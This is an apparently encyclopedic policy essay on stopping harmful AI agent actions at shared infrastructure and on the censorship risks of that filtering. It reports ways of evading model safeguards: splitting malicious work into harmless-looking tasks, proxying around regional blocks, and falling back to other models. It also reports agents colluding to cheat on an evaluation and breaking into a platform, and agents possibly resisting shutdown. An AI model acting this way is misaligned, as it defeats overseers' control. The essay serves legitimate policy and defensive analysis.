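# Blocking Harmful AI Agent Actions at Shared Infrastructure, and the Risk of Censorship

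## AI agents, shared infrastructure and what counts as censorship

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little human supervision of each step. Nearly everything an agent does passes through services that belong to someone else. One company hosts the model that picks the next action, another rents out the computer that runs the agent's code, and a card network or a blockchain moves its money. If an agent tries to empty a stranger's bank account, the people who built and run it could stop it, but so could the operators of those services. People disagree about whether the operators should block such actions or whether only the agent's makers and users should be responsible for stopping them.

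*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and traditional software. An agent can act on the outside world, for instance by booking a flight on an airline's website, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. An agent can also adapt to vague instructions, while traditional software needs exact ones. This flexibility makes agents useful but also hard to supervise. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives its author's own views, describes a case in which a journalist's shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first asking for confirmation.

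Most safety research tries to change the agent itself, by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues compare this to training drivers, and argue that roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. Their term "agent infrastructure" covers external systems built for agents, such as identity tags and ways to undo an agent's mistakes, but not basics like cloud computing. Shared infrastructure is a broader term for any service that many unrelated users depend on to act, whether or not it was designed for agents.

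A chokepoint is a part of shared infrastructure that most activity must pass through, so its operator can observe the activity and refuse it. Denton takes the idea from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who showed that global networks tend to concentrate around a few nodes, such as large banks and cloud companies. The programming interface (API) through which AI companies sell access to their models is a chokepoint. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that most people who deploy a capable agent call a model on a vendor's servers, because that is cheaper than running one and gives access to the best models. The vendor logs each call against an account. People who run a model on their own machines bypass the vendor entirely. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the same weakness in cloud computing. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud providers verify the customers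 who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify theirs. Alexander answered that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make such controls partly obsolete.

A company that trains a model and sells access to it is both an agent's maker and a provider of the infrastructure the agent uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that such providers have far more leverage over misuse than the businesses that deploy agents, because providers decide when to release a capability and who can have it. That leverage doesn't settle who is legally responsible, though. Denton notes that legal scholars have variously proposed holding the person who deploys the agent, the developer or the platform that hosts it responsible.

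### Four sources of a restriction

Filtering means refusing or delaying particular actions or users by a rule. The word is neutral and applies to both a spam filter and a dictator's firewall. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), an Internet Architecture Board document, separates the party that sets a filtering policy from the party that enforces it. The distinction matters because identical refusals can have different origins. If a payment company declines an agent's $5,000 payment to an overseas supplier, for example, the company may be enforcing its own policy or another party's.

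If the agent's owner has capped its spending at $1,000, a payment company that enforces the cap is only carrying out its customer's wishes, and the customer can raise the cap at any time. Few people would object to this or call it censorship.

The payment company may instead have its own rule against that type of supplier, perhaps because it has lost money to fraud involving such suppliers. The owner never agreed to this particular refusal but can switch to another payment company. Switching is harder when there are few alternatives, so a firm's private rule matters more at a chokepoint than in a market with many competitors.

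Another possibility is a legal order, which may be a statute, a court ruling or a sanctions listing. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and property that those under US jurisdiction may not deal with, and the list has included blockchain addresses since 2018. Such an order binds every firm in the jurisdiction, so switching to another firm there doesn't avoid it. But the rule is normally public and people can challenge it in court.

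Finally, an official may have pressed the company to act without issuing an order. American lawyers call this jawboning. The Knight Institute's *Jawboning and the First Amendment*, which deals with social media, describes it as informal government efforts to persuade, cajole or strong-arm private platforms. Much of it is legal. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, notes that people have long regarded much informal government action towards businesses as an ordinary part of holding office. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York financial regulator accused of pressing the firms she supervised to drop a gun-rights group, the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials violate the First Amendment if their conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. This test covers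 pressure to drop a customer for the customer's opinions, but it may not cover pressure to stop a payment for some other reason. Jawboning is also hard to detect. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*, a commentary on a bill against the practice, notes that courts can promptly review published statutes, whereas affected customers may never learn about private calls and emails.

Real refusals often mix these sources. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger et al., 2023) considers a hypothetical operator in a country where it is unclear whether the law requires it to block a criminal group's transactions. The operator might block them to lower its legal risk, to avoid helping criminals, or to look respectable to investors. An outsider would see the same blocked transaction in each case. Ethereum's operators were in roughly this position after August 2022, when OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program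 that hides the link between the sender and the receiver of funds. Many began to filter transactions, although lawyers disputed whether the sanctions obliged them to.

### Strict, weak and wider senses of censorship

Blockchain researchers use "censorship" in a technical sense. Wahrstätter and colleagues define two forms that apply to the ledger itself:

- Strict censorship occurs when a participant intentionally obstructs a transaction so that it appears in no block of the chain.
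- Weak censorship occurs when a participant intentionally keeps a transaction out of the next possible block, so that a transaction received at block *h* misses block *h* + 1 and gets in only later.

Transactions can also be blocked inside applications. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, can contain a block list, so that a transaction from a listed address is still recorded on the blockchain but has no effect. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose value tracks the dollar, freeze funds this way.

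The strict and weak definitions both depend on intent, which a blockchain doesn't record. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026), in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, drop that requirement and compare each block with the one a simple rule would have produced. The rule sorts the waiting transactions by the tip each offers per unit of computing work, then takes every one that fits. A transaction counts as censored if the rule would include it but the real block omits it. In their worked example, five public transactions compete for a block with 100 units of space. The rule skips one that is too large and admits the other four, which need 50 units in total. The actual builder takes only two of the four and gives 70 units to a transaction it received privately. The two left out count as censored, although the builder may simply have been maximising its income.

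By this measure, the average block in September 2025 censored 8.3 transactions. That number is a useful measure of delay, not a count of political or legal refusals. Delay can still do damage, because a bid that arrives after an auction closes is worthless even if the ledger records it.

In the wider debate, censorship means suppressing lawful activity. An action can be censorship in this sense but not in the blockchain sense, or the other way around. An operator that drops a thief's transfer of stolen tokens censors a valid transaction in the blockchain sense, because the protocol's rules contain no concept of theft, but it suppresses nothing lawful. A bank that closes a legal bookshop's account over the books it sells suppresses lawful activity without blocking a blockchain transaction. Much of the argument over filtering comes from people confusing the two senses.

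A filter with a defensible purpose can still overreach, which means it blocks lawful or harmless activity, either by error or because its rule expands. Barnes and colleagues describe authorities seizing a website's domain name because some of its pages are illegal. The seizure also cuts off email and other services under that name, and it blocks the pages in countries where they are legal. They attribute such effects partly to the process of turning a purpose into a law, then a regulation, then an operator's policy and then software, since each step can add unintended consequences.

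Capture happens when a government, company or campaign gains the power to direct a filter to its own ends. A captured filter can still be precise, and might block only a single journalist. Mistakes are a separate problem, since a filter might block thousands of people in error without anyone having captured it. Better accuracy would reduce those errors but would not protect the journalist.

### How an Ethereum block is made, and who can refuse

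Ethereum is a public ledger on which people transfer money and run smart contracts. A large network of computers keeps matching copies of the ledger and adds at most one block of transactions every 12 seconds. A transaction normally passes through several parties on its way into a block, and each of them can refuse it.

1. A user signs a transaction and broadcasts it, either from their own computer or through a company that relays messages to the network, known as an RPC provider. The provider can decline to forward it, as the provider Infura did with sanctioned users in March 2022. A user with the skill to run their own node can go around the provider.
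2. The transaction waits in the mempool, the public waiting area, of which every node keeps its own copy. A node can refuse to pass the transaction on, but its neighbours probably will. Users can also skip the mempool and send a transaction privately to a builder.
3. A builder, a specialised firm, selects and orders transactions to make the most profitable block it can. It can leave out anything it likes. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite evidence that two builders assembled over 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025.
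4. A relay receives the finished block, checks that it is valid and passes the builder's bid to a validator. As Monnot (2024), in *Beyond the Ethereum protocol*, explains, the relay sees the contents in the clear. It can therefore reject any block that touches a listed address.
5. A validator, picked at random for that 12-second slot, proposes the block. If it uses MEV-Boost, the software that connects validators to relays, it usually signs the highest bid without seeing what is inside, so it can't object to a single transaction. It can choose which relays to connect to, or build its own block. Few do the latter: Spiesberger, Beyer and Hartenstein (2026), in *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism*, found that 91.3% of blocks in 2025 came through such services.
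6. Other validators vote on the block. They could refuse to vote for a block because of a transaction in it.

Refusals by builders, relays and proposers mostly cause delay, because others get a chance to include the transaction 12 seconds later. If a share *p* of blocks excludes a transaction, and blocks are independent, the transaction waits 1/(1 − *p*) blocks on average. If 90% of blocks exclude it, the average wait is ten blocks, or two minutes. The real odds are worse because one dominant builder can win many slots in a row. Refusal by voters is far more serious. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that a chain of this type cannot withstand censorship once more than half of its validators directly take part, because the majority can reject every block that carries the unwanted transaction.

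Relays may not remain part of this chain. *Glamsterdam*, the Ethereum website's guide to an upcoming upgrade of the same name, describes how the protocol itself will handle the exchange between builder and validator, which would make relays optional. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), developers have scheduled a trial on a test network for 15 December 2026 but have no date for the live network.

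### Why Ethereum supplies most of the evidence

Anyone can download every Ethereum block and see which transactions it contains, and the main relays publish which blocks they delivered and for whom. Wahrstätter and colleagues used this public data to search 443,831 blocks from two months of 2022 for builders, relays and validators that never carried a Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal. Public dashboards track similar data daily, and *Price of Censorship* (2026) cites their estimate that about 35% of builders and half of relays filtered transactions in some form in early 2026.

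The counts have flaws. MEV Watch, one such dashboard, reports the share of relay deliveries made by filtering relays. Its staff decide by hand which relays filter, using public statements and a community list, without inspecting the blocks. The figure also leaves out blocks that validators build for themselves, which tend to be unfiltered, so it probably overstates filtering across the whole chain. In studies that look for missing transactions, a transaction may be absent only because it reached the builder late. Spiesberger and Hartenstein therefore count only transactions that had been circulating for at least three seconds before the slot began.

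Banks, cloud providers and AI companies publish nothing comparable. An AI company may describe a case it caught, as Anthropic did in November 2025 with an espionage campaign that used its model. But outsiders don't get the full record of what the company refused, for whom and why, so they can't work out how many of the refusals were mistakes.

Ethereum's filters have a much easier job than a filter on agents would. When Wahrstätter and colleagues wrote, the OFAC list held 132 Ethereum addresses, 90 of them belonging to Tornado Cash. A relay's software only checks whether a transaction touches one of them. (OFAC has said that the list doesn't name every address its targets use, so even here full compliance might take some judgement.) An agent's action rarely comes with a label like that. An agent that probes a company's servers for weaknesses may be working for a burglar or for the company's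 own security team, and the commands can be identical. To tell them apart, a cloud provider would need to know who hired whom and what the agent did before, and it would need to decide quickly for a huge volume of requests generated by other software. Ethereum's record is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could pick out a harmful agent, though it is good evidence of how operators behave once they are given a list.

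The consequences of refusal also differ. A transaction that one validator leaves out gets another chance 12 seconds later, with no effort from the sender. If a model provider closes an agent's account, the agent stops working until its owner finds another provider or persuades the first to reconsider.

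## How an agent's action can be blocked at APIs, clouds and payment systems

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to steal passwords from the customers of a small bank. The agent calls a model to write phishing emails and build a copy of the bank's login page. It registers a web address that looks like the bank's, rents a server for the fake page, opens email accounts to send from, and pays for these by card or in stablecoins. Agents already do work like this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, used AI workflows to research and register domains, set up the hosting, send phishing emails and check for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

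The operators of these services each see a different part of the campaign.

| Layer | What the operator sees | What it can refuse | Typical speed | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Instructions, drafts, code, account history | A request or an account | Seconds for a request, up to weeks for a ban | Classifier scores, patterns across sessions | Report a false positive or appeal a ban |
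| Cloud | Billing details, traffic volumes and destinations | A type of traffic, a server or an account | Hours to days after a complaint | Abuse reports, unusual traffic | Support ticket, on the provider's terms |
| Website or its delivery network | Page requests, network address, browser details, any signature | A page request or a sign-up | Milliseconds | Request rate, reputation, signature | Pass a test or write to the site |
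| Card network and bank | Payer, merchant, amount, time | A payment, a card or an agent's credential | Seconds | Fraud score, spending limits | The bank, then in some countries an ombudsman |
| Stablecoin issuer | Addresses, amounts, the public payment history | All transfers from an address | One block once sent, but the decision takes longer | Sanctions listings, police requests, tracing | The issuer or a court |

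### Model APIs: classifiers, bans and verified users

The model provider is the only operator in the table that can read the agent's instructions. Providers run classifiers, separate AI systems that score the model's inputs and outputs. If a score crosses a threshold, the system stops the request or cuts off the answer. OpenAI says it uses automated monitors of this kind to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity, in addition to training the model itself to refuse.

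Whether a classifier should block a phishing email depends on what the email is meant to do. The cybersecurity classifiers on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 are meant to block a prohibited category that includes phishing that delivers malware and setting up servers to control infected machines. Anthropic classes credential theft as "high-risk dual use", because security firms do similar things when hired to test a client's defences. It expects to block that category too until it can better recognise legitimate users. These classifiers don't cover a scam email that only persuades someone to send money, although separate ones may catch it. Security awareness training counts as benign, but an email written for a staff training exercise could be identical to one written for theft.

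Anthropic handles this ambiguity by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for other models, accepting more false alarms so that it would miss fewer harmful requests.

A user can also hide the purpose of a job by splitting it up. In another case in Anthropic's threat report, someone building fake login pages and malware broke the project into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the work arrived in pieces over later, smaller sessions.

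Providers therefore also review accounts over time, which lets them see how separate requests fit together. They usually respond to abuse by banning the account, but an account may be used by someone other than its owner, or by many people. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks, so banning the key's account would have cut off the victim as well. Another account belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the provider could only ban them all together.

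Banned users can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans in the second half of 2025. That is about one appeal for every 28 bans, and about 3% of appeals succeeded. These numbers don't show how often bans are mistaken, because a spammer with a hundred accounts has little reason to appeal, and a legitimate user may find it easier to switch to a competitor.

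At least some users have a lighter remedy when a single request is blocked. In a September 2026 letter reproduced on a third-party website, Anthropic (2026) directs a customer in its verification programme to a form for suspected false positives and promises to review the block. The form only helps people who know that a filter affected them. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

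Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals three levels of wider access, as of October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
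- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. Only organisations can apply, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target date.

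An applicant who fails can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it normally requires participants to let it retain their data.

OpenAI has a similar programme, now called Daybreak Access. Biometric Update reports that individuals must pass a government ID check, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device. Approved defenders get fewer refusals, but OpenAI still blocks credential theft and malware deployment.

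Verification can show whether a user has a plausible professional reason to ask, which no classifier can determine from a prompt. It can't show whether verified users are telling the truth about their current task. Researchers who lack the right documents or can't safely reveal their identity still face the stricter filter.

### Clouds: identification, complaints and suspension

The agent now needs to host the fake page. A cloud provider sees a payment method, a rented machine, and how much data goes where. It usually doesn't look inside the machine, and encryption hides most of the traffic, so to the provider a fake bank page with 500 visitors looks much like a bakery's website.

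A large harmful operation can look ordinary to a cloud provider. One criminal described in Anthropic's threat report rented ten Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that developers had left in the code. A security researcher might run the same job to warn the developers.

Cloud providers can limit some abuse with blunt rules that don't require reading anyone's email. Amazon and Google, for example, block outgoing traffic by default on the port that mail servers use to deliver messages to each other. This makes it harder to send spam from a newly rented server. An agent would have to use a commercial email service, which can watch for bounced messages and complaints.

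Otherwise the provider mostly waits for someone to complain. The bank or a security company finds the fake page and sends the provider an abuse report with the page's address. The provider can forward the report to the customer with a deadline, or suspend the server at once. Phishing pages are among the easier cases to judge, since anyone can compare the page with the real bank's. But the report usually comes after the first emails have gone out, and the agent may already have a second copy running elsewhere. Suspension can also harm an innocent customer. If the phisher put the page on a florist's hacked website, the florist's shop goes offline too.

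Identity checks would give the provider some information before anyone complains. On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would require American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It would also let the government restrict malicious actors' access to American clouds.

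Nearly three years later, there appears to be no final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy that draws on a March 2025 copy, lists the proposal as not enacted. The proposal's legal basis, a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015, still exists. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records its renewal in March 2026.

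People sometimes confuse this proposal with a newer rule that is in force but wouldn't affect the phishing agent. The Bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while a phishing page needs a small share of one ordinary processor.

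Identifying cloud customers better could also help other layers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, but several groups in its threat report got around this by routing their traffic through rented servers, some of them in the United States. The requests seemed to Anthropic to come from wherever the server was. The company renting out the server was better placed to find out who the customer was. Identity checks wouldn't stop someone with stolen documents, though, and the 2024 proposal covers only foreign customers.

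### Websites: signed agents and delivery networks

Next, the agent tries to open email accounts. The email company sees a sign-up form, a network address and some details about the browser. Many websites also route their traffic through a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that keeps copies of pages close to visitors and screens incoming traffic. Because it serves so many sites, it can notice when one address attempts sign-ups on hundreds of them. It can refuse a request, slow it down or require a test meant to tell humans from bots.

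A website can't rely on the model provider to stop agents from solving captchas or evading anti-bot systems. Anthropic, for example, puts both outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

Honest agents have a problem here, because a shopping agent and a spam bot can behave alike. Web Bot Auth, a design that engineers developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an agent identify itself with a cryptographic signature. It builds on a 2024 web standard called HTTP Message Signatures and works as follows:

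1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a known web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the name of the site and has an expiry time, which stops a thief from reusing it on another site or much later.
3. The site or its delivery network fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site then applies its own policy, which may be to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it.

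A valid signature proves which company's software sent the request. It doesn't reveal the user's purpose, and a phisher can leave the signature off and have the agent imitate an ordinary browser. Signing is therefore mainly a way to let known agents in. It would keep phishers out only if sites refused all unsigned automated traffic, which would also block hobbyists who run their own agents and some humans with unusual browsers. Those people would often get only an error page and perhaps a contact form, with no proper way to appeal.

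### Cards: spending limits and signed mandates

When the agent pays for its domain name by card, the bank that issued the card sees the merchant, the amount and the time. The bank can refuse the payment if the card looks stolen or the spending pattern is odd, but it can't judge what the customer will do with the domain, because a $12 charge looks the same whether the domain is for a bakery or a fake bank.

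Visa and Mastercard both announced payment schemes for agents in April 2025, and Denton mentions that PayPal has similar plans. The agent gets a token that replaces the card number, and the network can tie this token to that agent. The cardholder can set conditions, such as a maximum amount. The network can reject a payment that breaks these conditions, or cancel the token without cancelling the card. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of web signature as Web Bot Auth to help merchants recognise approved agents.

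Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, tries to record what the buyer actually wanted. Its basic unit is the mandate, a statement with a digital signature that reveals any later change. The original version has three types:

- A cart mandate records the buyer's approval of particular items at a particular price. It is for purchases where the buyer is present.
- An intent mandate sets conditions in advance for a buyer who will be away, for example two concert tickets for under $200.
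- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

If the buyer disputes the purchase, the signatures help show who approved what. They would have helped in the case of the journalist's $31 eggs.

Spending limits and mandates mostly protect an owner from their own agent. In the phishing example, the owner is the criminal, who can sign a mandate for a server and set whatever limit the campaign needs. The controls would be more effective if the phisher had hijacked somebody else's agent, because the purchases would probably fall outside the real owner's instructions. A signed mandate could also help the police trace a purchase.

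### Stablecoins: x402 and the freeze

The agent might pay in stablecoins. In May 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol for payments between software and websites. When the agent requests a service, the website replies with the web status code 402 ("Payment Required"), a price and an address to pay. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached. The site checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, often through an intermediary called a facilitator, and delivers the service.

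The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, so the seller may learn only the buyer's wallet address. A facilitator can check that address against a sanctions list and refuse to process the payment. But the seller can choose another facilitator or process the payment itself.

The stablecoin's issuer is harder to bypass. USDT and USDC, the two largest dollar stablecoins, are smart contracts that record how many tokens each address holds. To freeze an address, the issuer sends a transaction that adds it to the contract's block list. The tokens stay on the ledger, but the owner can no longer spend them.

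Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* that a freeze can come too late, because it is an ordinary transaction that has to get into a block. Suppose OFAC publishes a new listing, and the issuer and the address's owner both react at once. The issuer's freeze and the owner's transfer compete for a place in the next block, and the builder tends to put the one that pays more first. If that is the transfer, the owner can empty the address before the freeze takes effect.

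Wu and colleagues found that the contest between issuers trying to freeze money and owners trying to move it had escalated over the years. Some early freezes failed because the issuer hadn't allowed enough computing work for the transaction to finish. Later, the two sides bid against each other in public, then sent their transactions to builders privately, and finally some evaders paid block producers directly. A freeze can also fail because the owner moved the money before anyone started looking.

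A stablecoin issuer knows no more about a payment's purpose than a card network does, but it can act on evidence from the police or from companies that trace funds, even before any sanctions listing exists. Tether, which issues USDT, and US law enforcement froze about $344 million at two addresses linked to the Central Bank of Iran before OFAC added the addresses to its sanctions list.

Issuers can reverse a freeze, and Wu and colleagues found addresses that had later been unblocked, typically after a test, a mistake or a resolved compliance problem. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones, which it sometimes does to recover money that a user accidentally sent to a dead address. All these remedies depend on the issuer's cooperation, since the contract provides no appeal.

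### Who is liable when an agent pays a sanctioned party

Sanctions law gives payment companies their strongest reason to refuse. People and companies under US jurisdiction must avoid everyone on the OFAC list and may not deal, even indirectly, with anyone in a comprehensively sanctioned country such as Iran or North Korea. They must also block and report any property of a listed person that comes into their possession. Foreigners can break the rules too, often by causing an American to do so. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (2026), Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, ask how these rules apply when software makes the payment.

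Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that neither knew about the violation nor intended it. Suppose an American retailer tells its agent to pay a supplier in stablecoins, and the supplier's wallet turns out to belong to the Central Bank of Iran. OFAC could fine the retailer even though no human chose the wallet. But OFAC has broad discretion over which cases to bring, and it considers whether the company had controls in place, cooperated with the investigation and voluntarily reported the payment.

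Criminal penalties require a willful or knowing violation, but prosecutors can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A company could face charges if it knows its agent deals with poorly vetted parties in high-risk places and deliberately avoids screening them.

The rules were written on the assumption that a person is involved at some point. Compliance staff normally check who the other party is and may review a payment before it goes out, but an agent can pay without pausing for these checks. The law of agency is also hard to apply, because it defines an agent as someone who consents to act for another, and it isn't clear that software can consent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, has a closer concept in the "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to ask who controlled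 the payment, who knew or could have known about the risk, and who benefited, rather than whether the software is legally an agent.

On that basis, the article predicts that enforcement will reach the agent's deployer first, since it usually funds the wallet and sets the limits. A wallet provider may be exposed if it holds the keys, signs transactions or fails to screen them. A stablecoin issuer may also be exposed because it can freeze addresses, and new rules under the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, could add to its duties. The operator of a blockchain protocol is most exposed if it can control transactions, and probably less so if nobody can change the code. These predictions were published in July 2026, before any enforcement action over an agent's payment.

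If the forecast is right, the power to block a payment also brings liability. A wallet company that adds a filter can stop more bad payments, but the authorities can more easily blame it for the ones it misses. This liability gives companies that keep control a reason to screen heavily and protocol developers a reason to give up control.

Enzer and colleagues recommend screening when the owner delegates authority to the agent, when software checks a payment against policy, and again when the wallet signs it. They also suggest that the agent pause and refer suspicious payments to a human.

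These payment checks would do little to stop the phishing campaign. Sanctions screening is based on who receives the money, and the domain registrar, the cloud company and the email service are lawful businesses on no sanctions list, so the phisher's payments to them would pass every check. The screening is more likely to harm the honest retailer than the phisher.

### The trade-off between context and replaceability

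In the phishing example, the operators that see the most of the attack are mostly the easiest to replace. The model provider can read the phisher's instructions, but many other models can write a convincing email. The card networks are hard to avoid, but they see only a few small payments to ordinary businesses. Ethereum's validators are an extreme case, because a majority of them can block any transaction, yet they learn almost nothing about why anyone is paying.

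This pattern exists because services that handle all kinds of activity tend to use a standard format that leaves out most of the context. A card payment, for example, includes the amount but not the buyer's plans. AP2's mandates add some of that information back, but only what the buyer chooses to sign.

Anthropic's threat report gives examples of how replaceable a model can be. One platform served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. Its developer built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. In another case, a contractor used Claude to write surveillance software for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

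Still, a model is hard to replace if no other can do the job. Anthropic's policy on finding software flaws reflects this. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and tries to allow more of the searches that those models can already do. Even when a substitute exists, it may be less capable. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers protected the stronger ones. By contrast, a model is easy to replace for writing phishing emails, because older and freely downloadable models write them well enough.

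Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are a different kind of exception because they often know a customer's legal name and financial history and are hard to avoid. Denton argues that even an agent that pays in cryptocurrency depends on services that convert it to ordinary money. A bank may not know what a $12 domain purchase is for, but it might notice fifty strangers sending money to a new account.

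Some layers receive little information about an agent's action and are easy to replace. For example, an x402 facilitator receives a wallet address and an amount, and a seller can switch to another facilitator.

The most useful place to block phishing is the victims' email provider. The phisher chooses the model, the cloud and the payment method, but has to get past whichever email provider the bank's customers use. That provider can scan each message and detect near-identical copies arriving in thousands of inboxes. This only works for harms that pass through a service the victim has chosen, so it would not stop an agent from helping someone design a weapon.

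## The case for blocking harmful actions at shared infrastructure

Supporters of blocking at shared infrastructure mostly see it as a backup. They still want developers to train agents well and owners to supervise them, but doubt that this will always be enough. Chan and colleagues observe that limiting what an agent can interact with limits the harm it can do. This holds even if nobody understands why the agent is misbehaving or can reach the computer it runs on.

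### Why developers and courts may not be enough

One reason to want a backup at shared infrastructure is that developers' own safeguards fail. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially, so the rates may differ in real use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had worked together for days to cheat on their test.

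Another reason is that agents running on open-weight models have no provider to police them. Chan and colleagues suggest that the people and agents who deal with such an agent could partly make up for this by reporting its behaviour. The agent still has to log in to websites, send messages and pay for things, so the operators of those services can refuse it.

Agents also act faster than courts. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note that gives their own views, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that a payment may be impossible to reverse once it is legally final, and they see a "strong case" for being able to interrupt payments before then. According to Axios, OpenAI's new emergency procedure requires staff to pause an agent's activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A judge could hardly rule that quickly, which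 is a good argument for letting an operator refuse an action before a court has considered it, though a court could still review the refusal afterwards.

### Denton's argument: control the money

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, applied this reasoning to finance in a September 2025 blog post. The post is not an official statement of the Bank's views.

Denton starts from the worry that nobody may be able to switch off a capable agent, because it may resist shutdown and may run on several clouds in several countries. Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the earlier stage of training, when developers need huge numbers of advanced chips. Controls on chips do much less about a model that already exists, which can become more capable without much extra computing power if someone gives it better prompts or tools. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner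 calls this "unhobbling".

Denton treats access to money as one of these tools, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. Agents need money to act at scale. An agent with money can hire people for tasks it can't do, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertisements to influence opinion. In 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a captcha.
2. Financial activity is concentrated, detectable, quantifiable and excludable. Most payments pass through a small number of institutions, which can see them, measure them and refuse them. Advanced chips have the same properties, which is why people proposed controlling those.
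3. Institutions already use this power. The law obliges big banks, card networks and exchanges to monitor and restrict money laundering and payments to sanctioned people. Their enforcement doesn't have to be perfect as long as it creates enough friction.
4. Withdrawing financial access could therefore serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'" for an agent that no one can otherwise turn off.

The claim that agents need money is probably the weakest. An agent trying to grow over months by renting more and more computers would plausibly need money, but an agent that steals passwords is less likely to, since it can use other people's computers and accounts without paying. The phishing campaign in the previous section needed only a few small purchases, and a human accomplice could have made those.

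Another problem is that a bank can see every card payment its customers make but may not know whether the customer or the customer's software made it. A chip factory doesn't have an equivalent problem, because a chip is the same whoever orders it. The proposed controls depend heavily on distinguishing human from agent activity, and Denton accepts that the boundary between the two will blur.

### Why networks form hubs

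Denton relies on Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) for the claim that finance is concentrated. The article explains why global networks tend to form hubs. A newcomer usually gains most by connecting to whatever everyone else already uses. Central hubs also tend to be cheaper to run, and their operators tend to learn more from the traffic they handle. These advantages reinforce each other until leaving the hub makes sense only if many others leave at the same time.

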